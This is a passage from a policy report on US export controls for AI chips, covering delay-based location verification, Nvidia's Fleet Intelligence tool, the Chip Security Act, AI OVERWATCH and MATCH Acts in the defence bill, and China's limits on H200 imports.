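One method is a periodic audit, in which someone visits the approved site and counts the chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Bruna Avellar (2026) calls visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. An auditor can also direct a walk-through by video, which costs less but is easier to stage, especially now that AI can generate the footage. In-person visits can fail too, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

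Only companies headquartered in the US, and their subsidiaries, could also certify that all their chips are accounted for, and only if Commerce found that they keep continuous and secure control of the hardware. Microsoft could certify its own data centre in Johor, for example, but a Malaysian operator nearby would need an audit or a location signal.

The signal comes from the chip itself, and engineers call the method ping-based or delay-based location verification. It has to work even when the chip's owner lies about its location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, treats this requirement as central to the problem. Satellite navigation would not meet it, because the owner could feed the receiver a false signal.

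### What a delay proves

The check relies on a "landmark", a trusted server whose position the checker knows. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back. The server times this exchange. It also verifies the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied and that the reply is not an old recording.

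Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. So:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there cannot answer a Singapore server in under about 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed and cables do not run straight. The checker should still use the vacuum speed, since radio signals travel at nearly that speed.

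| Server | Chip | Distance | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | about 25 km | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Taipei | Fuzhou, China | about 250 km | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | about 310 km | 2.1 milliseconds |
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | about 2,600 km | 17 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | Shanghai, China | about 3,750 km | 25 milliseconds |

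The method cannot distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Johor. Ordinary network and software delays easily exceed a fifth of a millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond could come from either side of the strait. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles (32 kilometres), a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This matters little for chips in Southeast Asia, because a server moved from Singapore to Johor may breach its licence but has not reached China. Taiwan is harder, because a chip in Fuzhou would pass a limit of 5 milliseconds from Taipei. The checker would need a limit below 1.7 milliseconds and a good connection to every site.

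A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Relaying the challenge through Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't help, because the signature still has to travel back from Shenzhen. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server that sent the challenge. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in Singapore may take 30 milliseconds to answer if its traffic takes a detour.

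### Stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler's better option is to steal the chip's key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract it. A computer in Singapore could then sign every location challenge while the chip worked in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by physical traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests. Extraction is also slow for a smuggler with thousands of chips, since each has its own key.

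Keeping the chips offline is much easier. Avellar notes that signals reveal little during shipping and storage. A cluster in China can also train a model without responding to location checks. But missing responses are useful if someone monitors them. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 chips and 900 never respond, BIS has a reason to visit, and dummy servers will not help the company because they hold no keys. However, smuggled chips are hard to tell from idle ones, which is also why Megaspeed's missing chips are hard to judge.

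A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. It would pass a location check in either case. Location checks therefore do almost nothing to help enforce the November 2026 control on overseas data centres, because the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are in their declared locations.

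### What the Chip Security Act would require

In Huizenga's text, the duty covers chips under 3A090, servers under 4A090 and some related entries on the control list, but only products marketed for AI data centres. It excludes gaming cards and factories such as TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs. The duty applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already in foreign data centres, or the several hundred thousand smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are already in China, unless they change hands.

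The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) compared it with the May 2025 bill.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | within 180 days | within one year |
| Reports to BIS on suspected diversion or tampering | within 180 days | within one year |
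| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | must | may, up to two years after the assessment |

If the bill became law this month, exporters might not have to do anything until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030.

The committee also changed what the mechanism has to achieve. Huizenga's draft called for location verification, while the March text calls for a reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". Eastland describes the version now heading into the defence act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice between them could matter more than any of the deadlines. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judged methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability,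 and found signals more robust than inventory tools. Inventory monitoring relies on companies to report their stock honestly, and a front company could easily submit a false list.

The March committee text is stricter on reporting, however. Huizenga's draft required a licence holder to tell BIS only if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The committee text requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. A prolonged lack of response from a chip would therefore be enough to require a report.

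Both versions let Commerce keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, but neither requires it to. Rehman rightly wants the record to be compulsory, since a reply from Bangkok is suspicious only if the checker knows that the chip was supposed to be in Jakarta. CSET recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party) know every chip's intended location, even after several resales.

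### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently disagreed in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

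Foster is promoting a bill, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on the H100. The group also objects to the trade associations' demand that the checks be validated at global scale before the law takes effect, arguing that nobody will deploy them globally until a law requires it.

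CSET takes a position between the two camps. It thinks that signals are feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and cheaper than inspections in the long run, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It prefers a central signal system, with a few physical inspections to follow up the leads.

The industry's doubts are most convincing on the work of following up missed checks. Suppose the system covers a million chips and 1 per cent of them miss a month's checks for harmless reasons, such as repairs or a faulty network. BIS would have 10,000 chips to ask about every month. Many would be at the same sites, and an email would settle most cases, but the agency managed only about 1,400 end-use checks in fiscal year 2024. The signals would help BIS better choose which sites to visit, but people would still have to make the visits.

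### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already contains much of the technology needed to check a chip's location. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as an optional service that let customers monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors, and denied that the chips contained any tracking hardware. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relayed a Reuters report that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in.

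The customer installs a small program on each server, which reads data from the machine but cannot change its settings. Nvidia says the program can also collect measurements of a chip's configuration, which the chip signs with its built-in key. A remote service compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass establishes that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. To locate the chip, the software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

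The signed check works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia supports the H100 and H200 only for monitoring, although smugglers have dealt heavily in both. The CAIS Action Fund mentions prototypes that run on the H100, so the restriction looks more like a limit of the product than of the chip.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang answered questions in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported by late 2025. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip models it would cover or what would happen to a customer that refused.

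The requirement also leaves out traders, resellers and ordinary companies that buy servers for themselves, and the buyers in several alleged smuggling schemes presented themselves as such companies. Even where it applies, the customer runs the software and shows the results to BIS in an audit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch's finding that the tool gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. CSET proposes having a third party certified by BIS run the servers, so that no company that sells chips controls the evidence.

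A case that surfaced on the day of the announcement shows what a compulsory system could add. Servers with Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If those chips had been required to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur, their responses from Shanghai would have taken at least 25 milliseconds, or they would have failed to respond. Either result could have led BIS to question the customer within weeks.

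### Back doors, foreign buyers and deadlines

Nvidia's main public objection used to be security. In August 2025 it wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). China had just accused the company of hiding back doors in its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). A location check does not need a secret back door, since its design can be public and the chip only has to sign a number. Still, any new code gives attackers something to probe, and Huizenga's draft would direct Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would create vulnerabilities.

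Opponents also fear that chips could be shut off remotely. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's wording is weaker because it only provides that nothing in the law obliges Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not ban Commerce from requiring one, and Commerce would later gain the power to demand "enhanced" mechanisms.

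Some supporters want to go further. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a bill for next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. So the worry that tracking will lead to remote control is reasonable. Congress could address that worry by turning Huizenga's clause into a plain prohibition.

Foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to Washington, whatever the law forbids. How much information they give up depends on the design. A bare signal reveals a chip's identity and its rough distance from a server, while Fleet Intelligence also records how hard each chip is working, which a bank or a ministry might prefer to keep private. Buyers who already need a licence could benefit, because Huizenga's draft calls for faster licensing of chips with improved mechanisms. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence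 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, as saying that if promising to use the tool would help to win approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". A German company needs no licence for the same chips, so it would be monitored without gaining anything from faster licensing.

Rehman complains that the bill is too slow. But its deadlines are upper limits, and the March text calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, so Commerce does not have to wait for new hardware. CSET also favours a trial period in which companies choose their own methods. During a year's wait, however, smugglers would bring another 280,000 chips into China at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

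Rehman also objects to the bill's "periodic" audits because operators can anticipate them, whereas nuclear inspections include visits at short notice. The bill's wording does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits when it writes the rule. An inspector could also have the chips on the racks sign a challenge on the spot. This would expose an operator that had borrowed servers for the day, because the borrowed chips would sign with the wrong keys.

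## Export-control bills in the annual defence act

If Congress enacts the Chip Security Act this month, it will be as a small part of the annual defence act, which sets military policy and authorises the Pentagon's budget. Congressional leaders have cleared two more bills to go in with it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and anything more powerful, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent the three bills needed. As of 6 December no final text had appeared and neither chamber had voted on one.

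### A law that passes every year

The defence act has passed every year for half a century, as Eastland notes, and hardly any other policy bill is sure of a vote. The Remote Access Security Act, for example, has been pending in the Senate since the House passed it in January. Some bills do advance separately from the defence act. On 2 December, members of both parties and both chambers announced an agreed text for a ban on Chinese cars. The House has listed it for a vote between 9 and 11 December, according to *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026). Under the fast procedure its sponsors chose, it needs a two-thirds vote in the House. The Senate must then pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January.

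Chip clauses in the defence act are also harder to veto, because the president cannot strike out one clause and sign the rest. The act for fiscal year 2027 would authorise $1.15 trillion and raise soldiers' pay, by 5 to 7 per cent in the House's version and 3.6 per cent in the Senate's. Trump did veto a defence act in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode the veto nine days later.

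Congress has often passed export controls as part of the annual defence act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is part of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would add a section to the 2018 act. In the defence act for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's arms rules because it feared that technology was reaching China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites this move as a precedent for the present bills. The annual act also includes some measures that have little to do with the armed forces. For example, the act for 2026 lets trained local police take action against dangerous drones, according to Lawfare.

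### Who has to agree

The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version of the act. In 2026 the House committee approved its text on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee followed on 12 June by 18 to 9, after a week of closed sessions (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Members then try to add amendments on the floor. The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

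Senate leaders put the three chip bills into the defence act's "manager's amendment", a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer together. On 14 July Democrats voted against opening debate on the act because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reprinted. Four months later the chip provisions were still in a proposed Senate amendment, and the House's version had nothing comparable, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

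Negotiators from both chambers then settle a single text in private, and each chamber votes on it before it goes to the president. The leaders of the armed services committees, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House, run this stage. Clauses on another committee's subject usually need that committee's agreement too. Export controls belong to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, and the Senate Banking Committee, chaired by Scott, so either chair can hold up a chip clause that most of Congress supports. Party leaders also have a say. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November both Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed chip restrictions.

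### 2025: American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 was meant to give American buyers first call on AI chips. It joined the Senate's defence act on 2 September, nearly two months after the Senate committee had approved its own text on 9 July, the date given in Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) sets out the first version. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more, half of BIS's main limit, would have needed a licence for any foreign buyer, even one in an allied country. The seller had to certify that:

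- American customers had been offered the chips first;
- no American orders were waiting;
- the export would not delay American deliveries or use up factory capacity they needed;
- the foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms;
- the buyer would not use the chips to undercut American companies outside its home market.

If one certificate was missing, the government had to refuse the licence.

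Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that chips were scarce, so "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". Nvidia replied that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and enlarge the market for American firms. Carson had the stronger argument in the short run, because TSMC can only make so many chips in a year. Over several years Nvidia is partly right, since foreign orders help to pay for more factories. The bill's harshest condition was the one about waiting orders. Nvidia's newest chips usually have a waiting list, so for those chips the bill came close to a ban on exports.

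By October the bill's sponsors were presenting a narrower version, which held back exports only to China and other adversaries while Americans were waiting, as quoted in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The Senate passed its defence act that month with 77 votes in favour. Microsoft supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. Microsoft buys AI chips in very large numbers and would have moved up the queue.

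The House's version did not contain the GAIN AI Act, so the negotiators had to decide whether to include it. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's backing, and the negotiators dropped it. They released the compromise, more than 3,000 pages long, on a Sunday night in December (MeriTalk). Trump then announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Senate approved the final bill on 17 December, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

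A measure could reach the final act without being in the House's text. Curbs on American investment in Chinese technology, like the GAIN AI Act, had been in only the Senate's text, and the final act contained some of them. White House support did not guarantee inclusion. Trump wanted to override state AI laws, but many members of both parties opposed the proposal, and the negotiators left it out. They also left out the GAIN AI Act, which the president opposed and the House had not voted for.

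Part of the bill survived in the H200 rule of January 2026, which makes sellers certify that exports will not delay American orders. Banks, its Republican sponsor, says the rule adopted the bill's core principles, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). But the rule has no condition on prices and applies only to older chips for buyers in China, and BIS can repeal it at any time.

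When Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the best chips should go to American companies, Banks replied that "Nvidia spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists in this town" to defeat a bill with that aim. Huang said he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, a comment he had made to reporters a year earlier.

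### AI OVERWATCH, from text to text

Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on 18 December 2025, ten days after the H200 announcement. The bill would put every controlled chip under one procedure. BIS would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each application it meant to approve for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, and then wait 30 days. Congress could block the sale in that time by enacting a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto. The bill would also cancel all existing licences for such sales. It would cover chips with fast memory as well as those with a high TPP, so the H20, whose memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second exceeds the bill's limit of 1,400, would need the same review.

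By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, Mast had split the chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, while licences for weaker ones would still go through the 30-day procedure. In June he offered this version to the House as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It restricts any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, but Nvidia's B200 does not. BIS had used the same TPP limit in its January rule, so the amendment would put the administration's own limit into law.

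His amendment also restricts any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the ordinary licensing thresholds for TPP and density. Khawam expects this to stop companies from designing new chips to stay below the limits. But the ban on new chips has no test for memory speed, so it would not cover a chip launched in 2027 with the H20's TPP and density. That chip's fast memory would still put it in the weaker group, so BIS could license it after notifying Congress.

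Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 30 April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) covers the same two groups of chips and has the same 30-day wait, but leaves out the clause on joint resolutions. In July it went into the Senate's defence act, with the ban on the strongest chips cut from two years to 18 months.

| Version | Blackwell-class chips for China | H200-class chips for China | How Congress could stop a sale |
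|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Licence possible | Licence possible after 30 days' notice | Joint resolution, with a fast track to a vote |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Always refused | Licence possible after 30 days' notice | No special procedure |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Always refused | Licence possible after 30 days' notice | Joint resolution, no fast track |
| Senate defence act, July 2026 | Refused for 18 months | Licence possible after Commerce certifies the sale to Congress | None in Banks's summary |

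Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) describes the July version as affirming Trump's policy. Before approving weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports will not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break the existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions largely match those in BIS's January rule. Mast's version is much stricter. Commerce would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military or surveillance, even indirectly, and that the sale will not harm America's lead in installed computing power. Every H200 delivered to China shrinks that lead slightly, so an official who took the second condition literally could not certify any H200 sale to China.

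In the latest changes, the White House added provisions against remote access to overseas data centres by Chinese companies. Eastland names Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, as a backer. If the provisions resemble the November 2026 rule, they would give BIS a firmer legal basis for a control that lawyers expect companies to contest. Accounts differ on how long the ban on chip sales would last. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a revised text that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Eastland, reporting after Scott's approval, says the ban would last at least 18 months. Several drafts were in circulation, so her later account is the better guide until the final text appears.

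The April and June versions of the bill would benefit American cloud companies by exempting "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements when they install chips outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. To qualify, a company must keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and owners from the countries of concern may hold no more than 10 per cent of the company. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, endorsed the bill and listed the faster route for exports to allies among its main features. The exemption does not mention the data-centre control of November 2026, which BIS wrote later, so without an update Microsoft or Amazon would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from abroad.

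### What a 30-day review could do

Congress copied the 30-day procedure from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which covers foreign sales of weapons. Khawam writes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under that law but have never stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolutions.

The timetable would make it even harder to block a chip licence. Mast's text blocks a licence only if Congress *enacts* the resolution within the 30 days. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. A president who used all of them would leave about 18 days for both chambers to pass the resolution and then override the veto. The first House bill gave resolutions a fast track to a vote, but under the June amendment they would have to compete with other business for floor time.

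The procedure could also matter by encouraging informal consultation. For arms sales, the State Department informally shows planned deals to committee leaders, often 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a senior member objects, the department usually waits and negotiates. Khawam thinks most oversight of arms sales happens through this practice, which depends on goodwill. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel despite a committee member's objection, and the member had no legal remedy. Commerce does not routinely consult committee leaders this way on chips, and the bill cannot create that habit.

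If the notices stay in the bill, committees will at least see each buyer before the sale, rather than months afterwards as with the H200 licensing records. BIS expects about 100 extra applications a year under its H200 policy. If it approved them all, committee staff would have about two to study each week, which is manageable if they have the technical help to judge them.

### The MATCH Act

The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment. Its sponsor is Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican. American law already limits what American toolmakers can sell to China, but Chinese factories also buy from ASML in the Netherlands, whose scanners print circuit patterns on silicon, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill would first require US officials to negotiate with allied governments for tighter controls. If the talks failed, the administration would have to apply American controls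 directly to the foreign companies' sales.

The bill has become milder. An earlier version would have stopped foreign toolmakers from sending engineers to maintain restricted machines already in Chinese factories. The current version would let them do so with American permission, which BIS could grant or withhold case by case. This is a real concession, because complex machines need regular servicing to stay accurate. The toolmaker ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

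Supporters of the chip bans have good reason to want this bill too, because foreign machines help Chinese factories make replacements for the chips that American firms may not sell to China. The cost would fall mainly on companies in countries whose cooperation the United States needs.

### Who pushed and who resisted

The dispute over OVERWATCH began inside the Republican Party. Days before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, using similar phrases and, in two cases, the same typo. Khawam reports that the publication Model Republic linked several of them to a public relations firm that has run undisclosed paid campaigns, but did not identify who paid. One of the influencers, Laura Loomer, argued that the bill would take control from Trump and that a Democratic House under Jeffries "could greenlight sales of these chips to China".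 Mast dismissed this as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Loomer was wrong about how the bill works, because it let Congress block sales but not approve them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that accused the bill of limiting the president's authority over chip exports, which it would do.

In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove the OVERWATCH provisions and soften the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico story relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued, as the industry usually does, that broad restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act.

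This time it failed. Democrats won both chambers in November, the scandal over Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive gave supporters in both parties a reason to press their case, and Mast released the licensing records. The White House did not repeat its opposition of the year before. According to The Korea Times, it supplied language for OVERWATCH and technical comments on the MATCH Act but had endorsed neither as of 11 November. OVERWATCH had also moved towards Trump's position. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the present text would let him keep licensing the H200. Summing up the three bills on 3 December, Warren described OVERWATCH as "Don't send chips to China", which considerably overstates what it does.

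Some supporters would have gone further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants to ban all AI chip exports to China because he thinks no set of licence conditions can be enforced. Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic has compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Rocco announced in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, endorsed all three new bills.

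### Does chip policy belong there?

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues for a defence act without chip provisions. He takes a warning from the satellite law that Khawam uses as a precedent. After Congress moved satellites to the State Department's list, foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts, which buyers could launch without US approval. Congress did not let the president move satellites back until the defence act for 2013, about 14 years later.

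Among the 2026 bills, the comparison with the satellite law fits the MATCH Act better than OVERWATCH. The satellite law burdened sales to friendly countries, while OVERWATCH restricts sales only to China and a few other adversaries and, in its earlier versions, eased sales to allies. Under the MATCH Act, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that loses Chinese orders because American law covers its machines has a motive to remove the American technology that brings them under that law. The softer rule on servicing reduces that motive a little.

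Supporters have a strong case for not leaving these decisions to the executive, because the government has already reversed itself on both the H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule. Members of Congress also distrust how Commerce uses its discretion. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, let Nvidia's top lawyer speak to the department's enforcement officials about their Megaspeed investigation, and that the officials told the lawyer that sharing details would be "highly unusual". A company planning a factory or a data centre could rely on a statute for longer than on a BIS rule, whether the statute tightened or loosened controls.

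If Trump signs the act in late December and the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales starts then, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. The original two-year ban would have ended only a few weeks before his departure. Shortening the ban looked like a small concession in July, but it could return the decision to Trump unless the final text sets a later date or Congress renews the ban.

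Khawam would prefer a duty to notify Congress over a flat ban. He argues that a ban can stay in force through inertia after the reasons for it have gone, while a duty to notify adapts as the technology changes. He concedes that notification works only if the executive treats it as legitimate, and this administration resisted the idea. An end date on a ban deals with much of his worry about inertia without relying on anyone's goodwill.

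The criticism that the bills received little scrutiny is partly fair. The House Foreign Affairs Committee heard witnesses on chip sales and voted on versions of all three bills, which is more than many clauses in a defence act get. But committees did not vote on the White House's additions about data centres, which came months after the OVERWATCH vote. The final text may again reach members only days before they must accept or reject the whole act. The closed negotiations also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. No member of Congress cast a recorded vote to remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and none has cast one on the shorter ban.

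The objection that export-control bills are not relevant to defence is weaker, given the drones and the satellites. AI chips have obvious military uses, and Mast's amendment would have required the Pentagon to report every year on how China's armed forces use AI.

The next Congress could not count on the president signing a separate chip bill, or on the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Putting the bills in the defence act largely avoids that problem, which makes it worth the poor procedure to people who have already seen one chip bill pass the Senate and go no further. Supporters often cite the deadline of 3 January, when every bill that has not passed will lapse, but the next Congress will be at least as friendly to the bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, Jeffries is in line to become Speaker, and many Republicans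 support the bills too.

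## Rules and counter-measures of other governments

An American licence lets Nvidia ship H200s to a Chinese company, but the Chinese government decides whether the chips may enter the country, and it has let in few. It also controls exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Malaysia and Singapore, where many chips are traded, have to decide how much to help enforce American law. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan restrict what their own companies may sell to China.

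### China's limits on Nvidia chips

Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of the H20 within weeks of Washington's promise to let sales resume. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. From about August the government effectively blocked H20 sales, according to The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

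In January 2026, the same week that BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the chip was not permitted. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons, and Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered the two million or more H200s that Chinese companies had already ordered.

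China's limits on Nvidia's H200 chips were probably meant more to protect Chinese chipmakers than to win concessions, since they have lasted through three meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping this year. In Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026), Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group suggests that Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get" before a planned visit by Trump.

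By the summer the Chinese government was rationing the H200 instead of blocking it. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips to train models, but should prefer Chinese processors to run them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James puts each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

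By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the city has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there under a BIS licence and still need Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, that many chips would sell for about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, and much less before that. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the stock as sold, or the two people overstated the number.

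Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. At the end of October, a mainland trader was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At such prices, smuggling chips past Chinese customs is profitable too, and intermediaries have already brought in small quantities.

### Domestic chips in state-funded data centres

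The government also steers public money towards Chinese chips. In autumn 2025 regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* notes that the government never announced this guidance and that officials would review projects further along case by case.

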